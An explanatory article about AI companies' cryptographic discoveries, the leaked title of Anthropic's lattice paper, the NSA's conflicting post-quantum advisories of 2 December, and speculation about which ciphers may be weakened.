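Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government on 16 November. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the Guardian was reporting by 28 November, 12 days later, that AI companies were holding back important findings about encryption. The rumours may have concerned other discoveries as well.

The title of the main paper became known before the paper was released. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the title, a short fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same fingerprint. Tsai quotes Aaronson's account of this. The title was hard to hide because guesses were easy to check against the hash, as with the encryption keys in Oliver Habryka's argument.

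The partial leak did some harm. People speculated that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet and cryptocurrencies, while those who had read the drafts mostly kept quiet. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a copy, said publicly that Bitcoin was unaffected. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic had left this reassurance to "random folks like me". Anthropic could have avoided much of the alarm by saying earlier what its results did not affect.

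### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic published its papers, the NSA advised the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed recent discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat".

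On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) quotes them as saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Hindustan Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements and got no explanation from the White House or CISA.

The statements are compatible if the threat is immediate but narrow, which is how Mozilla's engineers chose to treat it. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that a rich state may now be able to break at least one common public-key system, but only to attack a few valuable targets. Nobody had given Mozilla the details, but it understood that there had been a substantial advance using ordinary computers, which would be a very different discovery from Anthropic's quantum method.

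Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting the government's advice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further in his own post: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." He did not say what it was. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes a report in The Register that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat from it.

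Cloudflare, the American agencies and at least some British officials therefore knew something. The other seven signatories may have known as much or only endorsed advice they already agreed with. By 3 December, no official had named the companies that made the discoveries, the ciphers affected or the computing power an attack would need.

### Guesses from the NSA's list

The NSA's advice contained a possible clue. The agency told operators to find and flag most elliptic-curve cryptography, which does the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys and protects much of the web's traffic. It exempted two large curves, P-384 and P-521. It also accepted RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince*.

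Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography software for the programming language Go, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) the same day. He concluded that the popular 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might be safe for now. Prince, who was not free to say as much, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He may have known of a wider problem or simply been cautious.

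The list may simply repeat the NSA's old rules with more urgency. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the government had not approved any of the flagged methods for its most sensitive networks. The NSA dropped P-256, one of the main 256-bit curves, in 2015, and no attack on it has come to light since, according to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*. Kobeissi called the idea that the curves are broken a hypothesis, and it will remain one until somebody publishes an attack.

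The list may still help outsiders find whatever the companies found. The NSA would not describe the flaw it fixed in SHA in 1995, but the fix showed researchers where to look. A warning about unspecified ciphers reveals less, but it gives mathematicians and anyone with a capable model a reason to search now.

If an attack does work on ordinary computers, digital signatures are the more urgent problem. Companies have upgraded encryption first because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later. Signatures seemed likely to stay safe until quantum computers arrived, since a forger has to fake a signature at the time of the attack. Xataka describes a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures. Sixteen signed with the P-256 curve, and anyone who could break it might be able to impersonate those sites.

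Official deadlines reflect the older view of the danger. A June executive order, summarised in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for protecting the government's most valuable systems. Matishak and Martin report that the 2031 deadline applies to digital signatures.

### Why a link to Anthropic's papers is unproven

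Some evidence suggests that the NSA was not responding to Anthropic, even though Anthropic had given the government its drafts 16 days earlier. The NSA referred to several companies, and it urged operators to adopt the lattice standards that Anthropic's main paper examines, which it probably would not have done if it were warning that lattices were weak. Anthropic's attack also requires an enormous quantum computer, so it does not easily explain the NSA's advice to act immediately.

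A link between Anthropic's papers and the NSA's warning is possible. Web browsers already use ML-KEM, so it is one of the "systems currently in use", and the agency may have counted the papers among several disclosures. Other companies were working in the same area. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential ones. Those attacks build on a mathematical result from OpenAI, and nothing public connects them to the NSA's warning either.

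### Who learns first, and who else knows

The order of events supports the access claim. Anthropic gave the government its lattice results two weeks before the public saw them, and several companies told officials about discoveries that were still secret in December. No law appears to have required the companies to disclose; they chose to, as security firms had done for years with computer viruses. This record would not include companies that told officials nothing.

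The government also received less than the claim might suggest. Officials learned what the models had found, but that does not mean they obtained the models. They were not always the first to receive the findings, since the outside cryptographers got the lattice papers on the same day.

A discovery like this is valuable to an intelligence agency even for a short time. If the NSA learned how to break a common cipher, it could use the method on messages it had recorded years before, which the senders can no longer re-encrypt. The NSA protects American networks as well as spying on foreign ones, so it could sincerely urge its own side to change ciphers and still exploit everyone who was slow to follow. It is not publicly known whether the NSA is doing this.

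Keeping such a discovery secret for years looks much harder. IBM stayed silent about its attack on DES for sixteen years, but in 2026 several competing companies had models that could do original mathematics. Prince appears to say that at least one company outside the group that made the discoveries had also received a briefing. An American agency can ask these companies to keep quiet, but it has no such influence over developers in China, whose open-weight models were only about four months behind on common tests.

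That four-month figure is a poor forecast for mathematics, because Anthropic used unreleased models and a difficult proof may take a lot of computing power, expert guidance or luck. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, has asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks as well as their successes, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). A company's failure to break a cipher after trying hard would suggest that its rivals, and perhaps the agencies, were not about to succeed either.
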